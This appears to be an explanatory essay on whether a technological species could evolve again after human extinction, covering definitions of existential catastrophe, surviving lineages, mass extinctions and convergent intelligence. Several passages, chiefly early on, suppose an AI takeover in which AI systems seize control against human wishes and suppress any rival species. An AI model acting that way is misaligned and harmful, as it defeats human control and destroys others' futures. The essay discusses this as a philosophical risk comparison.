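# Could intelligent life evolve again after human extinction, and would AI prevent it?

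## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, whatever happens to other life. A pandemic that infected only humans could cause it and leave other life much as it was. Other animals would continue to evolve, and over millions of years one lineage might produce a species able to build an advanced technological civilisation. This possibility is called re-evolution. The term refers to a later species, perhaps a very different one, reaching a level of ability similar to ours. It does not refer to the return of *Homo sapiens*, which would require evolution to reassemble one particular genome of billions of base pairs.

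An AI takeover could also end with no humans alive. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world and its resources against human wishes, so they would still occupy Earth after humans were gone. The AI might cover the land with its own machinery, so that no later species could evolve, or it might only watch for rivals and stop any species from building an advanced civilisation, even if many animals survived. Foreclosure means preventing another advanced civilisation from evolving in either of these ways. Because of this difference, some writers conclude that AI takeover is worse than other routes to extinction, even if both kill the same people.

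Their reasoning runs like this:

1. What matters most in the long run is the future of intelligent life, whether or not the beings who live it are human.
2. Some events that would kill every human would leave animals from which another intelligent species could evolve.
3. An AI in control of Earth would prevent this.
4. So, if the two are equally probable, AI takeover destroys more in expectation than an extinction that spares the animals.

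"In expectation" means weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Set the value of a future shaped by humans at 1. Let *p* be the probability that, after a pandemic, a later species evolves and reaches an advanced civilisation, and let *r* be the value of its future as a fraction of ours. In expectation, the pandemic then destroys 1 − *pr* of that value. AI takeover destroys all of it, provided that no later civilisation can arise and that whatever the AI does with the planet is worth nothing. The difference is *pr*. If either *p* or *r* is close to zero, the difference nearly vanishes, however large the other is.

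Most of the argument's premises are empirical, though nobody can test them by experiment. They concern which animals would survive, how likely one of them is to evolve high intelligence in the time Earth has left, and what an AI in control would do about it. The claim that the future of intelligent life matters most, whoever lives it, is moral. Someone who minds extinction chiefly because of the people it would kill, or who wants humanity in particular to continue, can accept every empirical premise and still see no reason to call AI takeover worse. The fraction *r* is partly empirical and partly moral, because it depends both on what a later species would do and on how good that would be. The value of the AI's own future is also partly empirical and partly moral, though short statements of the argument tend to set it at zero without comment.

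### Humanity, or intelligent life from Earth?

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the long-term potential of humanity or, on a wider definition, of intelligent life that began on Earth. The difference between the two definitions matters a lot here.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk broadly, as one that threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world government that permanently stopped progress would qualify even if it killed nobody. If every human died and a later species flourished, intelligent life from Earth would have been interrupted, perhaps for a very long time, but would have kept much of its potential. Read literally, then, the definition makes human extinction an existential catastrophe only if nothing adequate replaces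 humans.

Bostrom did not pursue the point, and elsewhere in the same paper he wrote as though the fate of humankind were the test. He defines "bangs" as sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. His list of them includes a badly programmed superintelligence that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, followed directly by a genetically engineered virus with a long latency and a high mortality. He classes both as bangs, although the superintelligence would leave no animals alive and the virus might leave nearly all of them.

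An AI is arguably intelligent life from Earth too, but Bostrom's definition can still cover an AI takeover through its second half, which concerns curtailed potential. His paper lists a flawed superintelligence again among the "shrieks", futures that realise only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom kept the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" when he revised the definition in 2013. *Extinction of the human species*, a review in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, still uses the phrase and treats human extinction as a separate term.

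Toby Ord, another philosopher, preferred the narrower wording in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, whose subject is "the permanent destruction of humanity's potential". The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that he writes of humanity because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, not because he thinks only humans count. He means the word to include their descendants. On this wording, a lizard civilisation in the far future makes no difference to whether an existential catastrophe has happened, because humanity's potential is gone either way. The post accepts the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe might in theory turn out not to be overwhelmingly bad, or not bad at all. The wider wording is also awkward, because nobody could say whether the death of all humans was an existential catastrophe without first estimating the chance of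 unrelated moral agents and guessing what they would do.

So the choice of words can affect whether people consider the argument at all. Anyone who counts existential catastrophes in Ord's sense and treats each as a total loss gives the pandemic and the AI takeover equal weight, without asking whether another intelligent species might evolve later. Bostrom's phrase leads directly to that question.

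The two readings are easy to confuse. In their defence of strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's important decisions, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that the chances of humanity re-evolving after extinction are tiny. This is hard to dispute if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Concepts of existential catastrophe* objected that the remark overlooks other intelligent species, and that human extinction is therefore not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

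Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys candidate definitions of the term. Greaves asks whether a definition should depend on how things actually turn out or on the prospects at the time. If it depends on how things turn out, whether a pandemic that killed everyone was an existential catastrophe might remain unsettled for hundreds of millions of years. Greaves also asks whether a definition based on prospects should measure lost potential or lost expected value. These measures also give different results if intelligent life could evolve again. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a later species, some potential would remain because a great future would still be possible, but nearly all of the expected value would be lost.

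Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that people who discuss the extinction of humanity disagree about what "humanity" means, and that what they ought to prevent often depends on what they value about humans. A later species might replace humans if what matters is the capacity to reason and act on moral grounds, but not if what matters is membership of our species.

### From a certainty to a probability

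The belief that nature would bring back what it had lost is far older than worry about AI, and for most of its history people did not treat it as a question of probability. Ancient philosophers held versions of the principle of plenitude, which says that whatever can happen will happen and, in stronger forms, will happen repeatedly. Aristotle's reasoning implied that if species could vanish for good, they would have done so already. The Roman poet Lucretius thought this world would eventually fall apart, but he denied that any kind of creature could have a last member, and he expected other worlds with other peoples on them. Descartes wrote that matter takes on every form it can, one after another, which implies that humans would return if they are one of those forms. Around 1800, the theologian William Paley still defended mice and mosquitoes as creatures that fill the places where people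 do not live, so that no region lacks sentient life. Confidence that intelligence would return weakened during the nineteenth century, as people came to accept that Earth had existed for a very long time before intelligent life appeared.

In the modern argument, the return of intelligent life is uncertain, and extinction caused by AI is treated as an exception. Paul Christiano, in his blog post *Sending a message to the future* (7 June 2018), proposed leaving messages for any civilisation that might come after ours. He works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. He said the messages would make extinction less bad only if AI had not caused it.

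Christiano expanded on this view a year later in a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He guessed that if something killed every animal larger than a lizard, lizards would more likely than not eventually give rise to a spacefaring civilisation, though he called the question very hard and was less sure of the outcome if only plants were left. He would prefer humans to build that civilisation, but if the choice was lizards or nothing, he was inclined to help the lizards. He considered which other value systems we should be happy to be replaced by to be among the most important open questions in philosophy.

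Christiano then qualified the argument by asking whether there was a realistic way for humans to die out without wiping out life on Earth, and without "replacing ourselves with say AIs pursuing very different values". The second condition is the AI half of the argument, which he made only in passing. He also thought the lizards' opportunity was fairly narrow. He expected whatever killed off humans to destroy most of the ecosystem too, except perhaps some kinds of bioterrorism, and he thought humanity was much more likely to survive and steer the future in a bad direction than to go extinct.

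Robert Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, used this idea to compare extinction risks. He wrote the post for the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, after a conversation with Ord, and was not sure whether anyone had made the argument before. He argued that people concerned with extinction, himself included, wanted to know how likely an event was to deny Earth a "grand future" of expansion through the galaxy, but had instead estimated how likely it was to kill all humans. The two probabilities differ by more for some events than for others, because a pathogen that spares other species leaves a better chance of such a future than an asteroid that kills every large land animal.

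Harling suggested new terms to separate the questions. A "human existential threat" would prevent humanity from attaining a grand future. He first defined a "total existential threat" as one that would prevent any intelligent life originating on Earth from attaining such a future, then noticed that intelligent life might also arise on other planets. An unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, might threaten that life too, which climate change on Earth could not. He therefore proposed "earth existential threat" for threats confined to life from Earth, leaving "total" for those that also extend to life from other planets.

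Harling makes the claim about AI in one sentence of the post, in a footnote to his rough estimates. He wrote that if an unaligned AI caused the extinction of humans, it seems that it would also cause the extinction of any equally intelligent beings that naturally evolved. This describes an AI that destroys such beings after they evolve, but the loss of the animals or habitats from which they would have to come could also prevent them from evolving at all. Harling gave no further reasons for the claim in the post, and his comparison between AI and the other risks depends on it.

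He concluded that risks that threaten more than human life, such as nuclear war and climate change, deserve more weight relative to pandemics than they usually get, and that money might move from work on pandemics to work on AI. He also concluded that existential risks and lesser global catastrophes differ only in degree, because each delays the date when intelligent life on Earth becomes safe, some by decades and some by millions of years.

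Replying to readers' objections under the post, Harling conceded that he had treated extinction and existential catastrophe as the same thing when he used Ord's probabilities. He agreed that he had not considered what values a later species would hold, but said these were unlikely to differ much between kinds of extinction. He also thought that a totalitarian regime that kept control for an extremely long time would probably prevent other intelligent life from evolving, which would mean that AI is not the only thing that could.

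Ord has since told Big Think that re-evolution is a kind of "safety net", which is "definitely something, but it's a much smaller chance than people imagine". He added that the extinction of all life on Earth would be "a lot worse", because every individual that could ever have lived here would be lost. The accompanying article was more optimistic, calling it overwhelmingly safe to bet that intelligence would evolve again in the 500 million years or so that complex life has left. It also listed AI, nuclear weapons and artificial viruses as things very unlikely to eliminate all life on Earth. Even if the article is right about AI, the argument could still stand, because an AI in control would only have to keep any other species from becoming a rival, which it could do without ending all life.

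## What would still be alive after humans were gone?

The probability *p* that another advanced civilisation follows ours depends on which animals the catastrophe leaves alive. *Not all x-risk is the same*, a forum post, sorts extinction risks by how far they reach. Its "human-bounded" category covers every event that kills all humans but leaves some life on Earth. That range includes both a disease that leaves chimpanzees healthy and a disaster that leaves only bacteria.

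Harling illustrated the difference with two scenarios. In one, somebody releases an engineered pathogen that does not spread to other species. In the other, an asteroid 15 kilometres across hits Earth and kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. He supposed, purely for illustration, that the pathogen had a 1% chance of appearing in the next century and the asteroid a 0.01% chance, so anyone who counted only human extinction would care 100 times as much about the pathogen. He then supposed that intelligent life would fail to return in 70% of cases after the pathogen and 95% after the asteroid. On those figures, the chance of permanently losing intelligent life is 0.7% from the pathogen and 0.0095% from the asteroid, which makes the pathogen about 74 times as likely to cause that loss. He also suggested that intelligent life might take 1 million years to return after the pathogen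 and 100 million after the asteroid.

With these invented numbers, intelligent life is six times as likely to return after the pathogen (30% against 5%), but the comparison between the two risks changes by only about a quarter because most of the loss remains in both cases. The animals would make a large difference only if the chance of a return after the milder catastrophe were high, probably well above 50%.

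### How much of our history would the survivors share?

The table below roughly compares groups of survivors by when their ancestors separated from ours. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives the dates for marsupials and monotremes. *Placental crises* puts the last common ancestor of all placental mammals at about 80 to 100 million years ago, so the ancestors of rodents can't have separated from ours before then. The other dates are standard approximate figures.

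| Closest relatives still alive | When their line split from ours |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 6 to 7 million years ago |
| Old World monkeys, such as macaques and baboons | 25 to 30 million |
| New World monkeys, such as capuchins | 40 to 45 million |
| Rodents | 70 to 90 million |
| Marsupials, such as kangaroos | 147 to 160 million |
| Monotremes, such as the platypus | 166 to 186 million |
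| Birds, lizards and other reptiles | about 320 million |

Evolution would continue from the surviving species, not from the ancestors alive at these dates. Crows have been evolving for as long as we have since our lineages split 320 million years ago, and a modern crow is far cleverer than our common ancestor was. The dates do indicate how many of the traits behind human technology, such as grasping hands and a large neocortex, the survivors would already have. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that lizards are "pretty big and pretty smart" and already most of the way to becoming a spacefaring species. If he is right, the last 320 million years were the easier part, and it matters much less whether the survivors are apes or reptiles.

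### Diseases

A pathogen that infected only humans would leave every other species alive, and many would do better without hunting, fishing and farming. A reader whom Harling called Carl thought chimpanzees would be well placed to follow our evolutionary path, since we shared an ancestor with them only millions of years ago. If primates died too, he thought more distant relatives might do so, and he gave intelligent life a fairly high chance of returning. A Live Science article also names chimpanzees and bonobos as possible successors, because they have opposable thumbs and already make tools in the wild. According to the article, developing tools like ours could take them hundreds of thousands or even millions of years.

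Bussiere (2016), in *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?*, argues that there is no reason to expect our successors to be especially clever or able to speak, because evolution favours intelligence only where it helps animals survive and reproduce. Bussiere was reasonably confident that the dominant species 50 million years from now would not be a talking chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have had as long as we have to evolve since our last common ancestor, and they have not developed humanlike intelligence or speech. They would need to change less than rats to do so, but that does not mean they would.

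The great apes are already in danger of extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main international list of threatened species, classes chimpanzees and bonobos as endangered. It classes both species of gorilla and all three species of orangutan as critically endangered, and fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans remain. People cause most of the decline by hunting and clearing forests, so our extinction would remove the main threats. If it happened this century, there would probably be enough chimpanzees left to recover. If it happened several centuries from now, the great apes might already be extinct. That would leave gibbons, most of which are also endangered, and then monkeys. Some monkeys are not in danger. Rhesus macaques, for example, live across much of Asia, often in cities.

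A disease that also infected other primates could have the same effect sooner. A virus enters a cell by attaching to a protein on the cell's surface, and closely related species tend to have similar versions of that protein. So a virus that kills humans is more likely to kill chimpanzees than dogs or crows. Ebola has already killed large numbers of gorillas and chimpanzees. Some apes in remote forests might escape infection, but the surviving groups could be too small to last. Even a pathogen that killed every ape and monkey would leave most other large-brained animals, such as elephants and whales, along with rodents and birds.

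Mirror bacteria could do far wider damage. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, judged that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. They explained how it might cause harm:

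- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would not fit. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that normally comes before an immune response, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
- Bacteria regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs. A healthy animal normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might go on multiplying until they killed it.
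- Many common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist both in the environment and inside animals. Their mirror versions could do the same.
- Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. They could therefore persist in soil and water and keep infecting new hosts.

Since none of this depends on adaptation to a particular host, the bacteria could infect an unusually wide range of species. The 38 authors, most of them sceptical at first, could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They claimed in their technical report that such organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction" (quoted by McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

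If mirror bacteria killed a substantial fraction of species, others would survive, but nobody can say which. Vertebrates, invertebrates and plants all seem to have similar weaknesses, so the survivors might include monkeys or nothing more complex than insects. The planet recovers after an asteroid strike, but mirror bacteria would stay and evolve, so any later species would have to come from animals that could live with them. Harling suggests that biological risks deserve less weight relative to nuclear war and climate change because they spare other species. That is true of a pathogen that infects only humans, but it may be badly wrong about mirror life. Some of the same authors later concluded in Think Global Health that the potential benefits of mirror bacteria do not outweigh the dangers, so perhaps nobody will make them.

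### Impact, cold and heat

The Cretaceous-Paleogene extinction, 66 million years ago, shows what can survive a large asteroid impact. The impact threw up enough dust and soot to block sunlight and stop plants growing. About 75% of species on land died out, according to *Resolving the relationships of Paleocene placental mammals*. The survivors included small mammals, lizards, turtles, crocodilians and some birds, which were the only dinosaurs left. Halliday, Upchurch and Goswami (2016), in *Eutherians experienced elevated evolutionary rates in the immediate aftermath*, reconstructed the family tree of placental mammals and found that fewer than ten lineages survived the extinction. All living placental mammals, including bats, whales and humans, descend from those lineages.

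Harling's limit of 25 kilograms comes from this event, though some of the crocodilians that survived were probably heavier. If a similar limit applied today, elephants and adult chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans would die. Most monkeys weigh less, but many depend on tropical forest, and forests collapsed over large areas after the impact. Rats, crows and parrots would be more likely to survive.

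Mammals grew large again quickly after the end-Cretaceous mass extinction. Palaeontologists in Colorado found an unusually complete series of fossils from the first million years afterwards, including at least 16 mammal species (Vernimmen, 2019, *New fossils offer rare glimpse at life after a global apocalypse*). *Exceptional continental record of biotic recovery after the Cretaceous-Paleogene mass extinction* reports that within about 100,000 years the number of mammal species had doubled, and the largest were nearly as heavy as the largest before the impact. By about 300,000 years, the maximum weight had tripled, mammals had more specialised diets, and the variety of plants had increased. This pattern may not hold everywhere, since about 80% of the known land sites spanning the boundary are in North America, according to *Brawn before bite in endemic Asian eutherian mammals after the end-Cretaceous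 extinction*.

Large brains took much longer to evolve. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), estimated brain sizes from CT scans of fossil skulls. According to SABC News, the sample included 28 specimens from the Paleocene, the first ten million years after the impact, and 96 from the following Eocene. During the Paleocene, mammals' brains shrank relative to their bodies because their bodies grew faster. *Pantolambda bathmodon*, a bulky plant-eater that Live Science describes as part dog and part bear, had a rather small head for its size. Several lineages separately evolved large brains, but only in the Eocene, and mostly through growth in the sensory regions.

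Bertrand and colleagues attribute the delay to weak early competition. While niches were empty, a mammal could succeed simply by being bigger, and larger brains became an advantage only once ecosystems had filled up. Whales took even longer to evolve larger brains. Most researchers date the first sharp rise in their relative brain size to about 34 million years ago and another to the middle Miocene, roughly 15 million years ago. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, argue that inconsistent estimates of body size distorted this pattern, so the dates are uncertain.

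If a similar impact happened now, large animals might return within a million years, but animals with unusually large brains might take ten million or more. The survivors would start with an advantage, because a modern monkey or parrot has a much larger brain for its size than mammals had 66 million years ago. It is less clear whether they would keep that advantage, because the same empty niches might again favour larger bodies over larger brains.

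The extinction also helped mammals. *Placental crises* dates the origin of placental mammals to at least 20 million years before the impact, but they grew large only after the dinosaurs had gone. A worse catastrophe is therefore not always worse for the evolution of intelligence. However, the large animals that an impact would wipe out today include some of the most intelligent ones.

Soot from cities burned in a nuclear war could cause cooling in a similar way, though probably on a smaller scale. Several years of cold and dim light would ruin harvests and starve many wild animals. Small animals that burrow, hibernate or eat seeds and carrion would do best, and the Southern Hemisphere might suffer less than the north. Chimpanzees live far from the likely targets, but the trees in their tropical forests cannot survive frost. A severe nuclear winter could plausibly kill all the great apes,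 but it probably would not kill all the rodents and birds. The Cretaceous-Paleogene extinction is a reasonable upper limit for the damage.

Extreme warming would be slower, which would give some animals time to move or change their habits. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) found some evidence that intelligence helps in a slow crisis. It compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out during the wave of extinctions around the last ice age. Allowing for body size and ancestry, larger-brained species were more likely to have survived, and the living species had brains 53% larger on average. Researchers usually blame those extinctions on hunting or a changing climate, so they are a fair guide to gradual change but little use for predicting what would survive sudden darkness after an impact.

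Warming would have to be far worse than that to kill every human, because people could retreat towards the poles with air conditioning and stored food. By then most large mammals would probably be dead, and the best candidates to evolve intelligence again would be small mammals, birds and reptiles in the coolest places left. The ancestors of mammals and reptiles survived even the end-Permian extinction 252 million years ago, which came with intense warming and killed most species on Earth.

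### Would anything that killed every human spare much else?

The main objection is that humans are very hard to wipe out. More than eight billion of us live on every continent, eat almost anything and store food. Carl pointed out that even if 99% of people died, as both of Harling's scenarios assumed, 78 million would remain. That is more than the population of the Roman Empire, and they would have modern farming knowledge and vast leftover supplies. Crocodiles and our own ancestors survived the asteroid, and we could also draw on food reserves, burn dead plant matter for energy and produce food without sunlight. He argued that an impact that killed every human would also devastate other species.

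Harling accepted that 99% was probably too low. He said humans would have been too heavy to survive the asteroid on biology alone, but agreed that technology could change the odds massively. Christiano expects that human extinction now would also destroy most of the ecosystem, which supports the same conclusion as Carl's argument.

The objection means that we have to ask what would survive the worst nuclear wars and impacts, rather than the average ones, because only the worst kill everybody. If five of a thousand possible nuclear wars left no human survivors, chimpanzees might survive 900 of the thousand but none of those five. With mirror bacteria, humans in sealed shelters might even outlive most wild mammals. Adamala and colleagues think countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics could protect only a fraction of life, and people would presumably use them on themselves and their crops.

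Carl was right to make an exception for a disease that killed humans without harming other animals. As people died and the survivors scattered, such a disease would run out of hosts before it reached everyone, unless other animals carried it without getting ill or somebody kept releasing it on purpose. In either case, it could go on reaching isolated groups for years and eventually kill everyone.

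Humans might also die out in stages. A war or pandemic could leave a few thousand people in scattered groups, and a run of bad harvests or an ordinary epidemic could kill the survivors over the following centuries. Other species would suffer only the first disaster, which need not have been nearly severe enough to kill every human. Carl's argument applies to extinction caused by a single event.

Some species could survive even a very thorough catastrophe. Humans have technology, but unlike rats, they are large, breed slowly and depend on farming. The asteroid killed three quarters of land species and left fewer than ten lineages of placental mammals, one of which led to us. So the objection applies strongly to chimpanzees but much less to small mammals, birds and reptiles. Any later intelligent species would more likely descend from something like a rat, a crow or a lizard than from an ape,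 unless humans died out from a disease that spared other primates or in a slow decline after a milder disaster.

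## Do other animals show that high intelligence evolves easily?

Unrelated lineages often evolve similar traits, which biologists call convergent evolution. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved wings. Octopuses have eyes with a lens and a retina, much like ours, although our last common ancestor with them could probably do little more than tell light from dark. Eyes that form an image may have evolved about 40 times, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). If high intelligence evolves as readily as eyes, the descendants of a rat or a crow could well become a technological species, given enough time. But it may never evolve again if it is more like the elephant's trunk, which evolved only once.

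In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that the evolution of something like a human is inevitable, and that mass extinctions only speed up what would have happened anyway. He reasons that life on Earth offers a limited set of niches, each with only a few workable designs. Stephen Jay Gould, also a palaeontologist, took the opposite view in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined replaying the "tape of life" from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animal fossils about 508 million years old. He thought the chance of anything like human intelligence appearing in the replay was "vanishingly small". According to *A Convergence of Minds*, an article on how Conway Morris's thinking developed, Gould took the image of the tape from a 1985 paper by Conway Morris, who later changed his mind.

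Gould's replay starts before any animal with a backbone lived on land. A later intelligent species would evolve from animals that already have legs, lungs and fairly large brains, so someone could agree with Gould and still expect intelligence to evolve again after humans.

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, distinguish "true convergence", where lineages reach the same result from very different starting points, from "Gouldian repetition", where they reach it because they inherited the same developmental machinery. *Anolis* lizards evolved the same few body types on one Caribbean island after another, but they were very similar to begin with. Powell and Mariscal argue that such cases do not count against Gould, because a different start might have produced no lizards at all. These cases are still good evidence about evolution after human extinction,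 because the surviving animals would have the inheritance that animals have now.

### The bird that evolved twice

Popular articles about re-evolution often mention the Aldabra rail, a flightless bird on an atoll in the Indian Ocean. Hume and Martill, in *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails*, compared fossils from before and after the sea covered the whole atoll, more than 100,000 years ago. Two wing bones from before the flood are almost the same as those of today's flightless rail. The flood must have killed those birds, since they could not fly away. A leg bone from about 100,000 years ago, after the land re-emerged, has the heavy build of a bird that was losing or had lost the ability to fly. Flying rails had evidently come from Madagascar again, and their descendants had again stopped flying. Hume told Gizmodo that this took 20,000 years or less.

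Flightlessness evolved again so easily because the parent species was still alive in Madagascar. The change was also fairly simple, since flight takes a lot of energy and is little use on an island without predators. The same flood wiped out a duck, a petrel and a small horned crocodile that lived only on Aldabra, and none of them came back. Humans are more like the crocodile, because the species we evolved from are extinct and chimpanzees are only our cousins. A later species would have to gain new abilities from a different starting point.

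### What can other animals do?

Some animals seem to plan ahead, which is one part of high intelligence. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box of food with a stone, then took the box away. An hour later, they offered each bird a tray holding the stone and some useless objects, and 15 minutes after that they brought back the box. The ravens chose the stone in more than three quarters of trials. Critics replied that the stone had already earned the birds food in training, so the ravens might have chosen it out of habit. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call had earlier found that bonobos and orangutans would save a suitable tool for up to 14 hours.

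A captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube in nine trials out of ten. Researchers later saw wild crows of the same species bending twigs, which suggests that Betty's technique was not purely her own invention. In an experiment in Thailand, two elephants had to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring food within reach, and they learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner. Some dolphins in Western Australia wear sponges on their snouts while they search the seabed, which calves learn to do from their mothers. Octopuses escape from tanks, unscrew jars and carry shells as shields, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Cuttlefish, whose lineage separated from ours more than 550 million years ago, can remember where and in what circumstances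 they learned something, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time.

Crows and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams but match chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams, on many tests, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. A small species that survived human extinction might therefore evolve an ape's intelligence without first growing to an ape's size.

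### Did birds and mammals become intelligent separately?

These abilities would be weaker evidence if birds and mammals had inherited them from their last common ancestor. Anatomists disagreed about this for decades. Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that circuits in bird brains resemble those in the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the bird circuits and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

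Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 used newer methods on the same question. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025) compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a similar relay, in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, to see when each part of the relay developed. In the main bird circuit the receiving neurons formed first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The bird and mammal circuits also grew from different regions of the embryonic brain. The researchers concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and become alike.

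In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba's team at Heidelberg compared individual cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. They found that birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, with mammals and reptiles, but that the excitatory neurons had diverged outside the hippocampal regions. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control each cell type, and they also found the inhibitory cells very similar. So birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits separately, using some of the same inherited cell types. The experts Quanta Magazine interviewed still disagreed about whether this made Karten or Puelles closer to right.

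Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied circuits that process the senses in chickens, mice and geckos, which are not especially clever animals. Concluding that planning and problem-solving also evolved separately goes beyond their findings, but it is reasonable because the common ancestor was a lizard-like animal that probably did little of either. Intelligence like a crow's or a chimpanzee's has therefore probably evolved at least twice among vertebrates, and octopuses evolved a third kind. These examples don't show how hard it is for animals with crow-like intelligence to evolve the ability to build a civilisation.

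### Do brains tend to grow?

Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, disputes Frank Drake's view that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily. Drake, the astronomer who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations, thought mass extinctions helped this growth because cleverer animals were more likely to survive. The evidence for his view came mainly from Harry Jerison's measurements of fossil skulls. Jerison used the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. The average living mammal scores 1 and humans score about 8.

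Lineweaver, an astronomer, objected that anyone who picks the most extreme feature of a living species and traces it backwards will see it shrink. Elephants' ancestors had shorter noses the further back one looks, but this does not show that evolution favours long noses. On Jerison's own graph, most lineages stayed at about the same relative brain size after they separated from ours. The exceptions were birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores. Lineweaver did not think even these were independent cases, because all these animals had inherited heads, brains and the genes for adjusting them from a common ancestor.

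Lineweaver's argument works well against the idea of a general trend towards intelligence. The fall in mammals' relative brain size after the dinosaurs died out is also a problem for Drake and Conway Morris. But intelligence could evolve again without a general trend, because only one lineage would have to change, even if thousands of others stayed as they are. A later species on Earth would also share our inheritance, unlike the aliens Lineweaver was writing about.

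His point about dolphins is harder to answer. His test of humanlike intelligence is whether a species can build a radio telescope, and dolphins have not built one despite having had very large brains for about 20 million years. A big brain is therefore not enough to pass his test, at least for an animal that lives in water and has no hands.

### Three long experiments

Lineweaver also argued that if humanlike intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved independently on separate continents. Australia, South America and Madagascar were isolated for tens of millions of years, but none produced a technological species.

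Australia had separated from Antarctica by about 35 million years ago. Its marsupials evolved counterparts to wolves, moles and flying squirrels, but nothing as clever as an ape. Madagascar has been an island for almost 90 million years. Lemurs reached it more than 50 million years ago, and one extinct species grew as large as a gorilla, but nobody has found evidence that any lemur made tools.

South America is the most informative case because the ancestors of its monkeys crossed the Atlantic from Africa, probably between 35 and 40 million years ago, and similar animals then evolved separately on both sides of the ocean. *A Convergence of Minds* reports that Conway Morris sees the large brains of monkeys on both sides as a sign that primates were bound to evolve them. But humans evolved only on the African side, while capuchins evolved on the American side. Capuchins crack nuts with stones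 and, according to excavations in Brazil, have done so for at least 3,000 years.

Three failures are weak evidence. If each landmass had had a 50% chance of producing a technological species, all three would have failed one time in eight. If each had had a 20% chance, all three would have failed about half the time. So the failures count against Conway Morris's claim of inevitability, at least over tens of millions of years, but they fit easily with a moderate chance. A later species might also have several hundred million years and the whole planet in which to evolve. And if a technological species had evolved earlier anywhere, it might have prevented humans from evolving, so we wouldn't be here to observe that success.

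### What does a civilisation need?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating intelligence as a single trait. A technological civilisation needs several traits together, and some of them have evolved far more often than others.

| Trait | Examples outside the human lineage | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible problem-solving | Crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses | Several |
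| Body parts that can handle objects | Monkeys' hands, elephants' trunks, octopuses' arms, parrots' feet | Several |
| Life on land | Vertebrates, insects, spiders, snails | Many |
| Control of fire | None | One |
| Learning from others | Apes, whales, crows, parrots | Many |
| Knowledge that builds up over generations | Limited forms, such as changing whale songs | One in its full form |
| Language | Parts of it, such as learning new sounds | One in its full form |

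Many animals have several of these traits but lack another important one. Dolphins learn from each other and imitate sounds, but they cannot light a fire under water, so they could not smelt metal. Octopuses have eight dexterous arms, but most live for only a year or two and die soon after breeding, so they have no chance to teach their young. Elephants live on land for decades in close families and have trunks that can pick up a coin, but like crows and chimpanzees, they lack fire and language.

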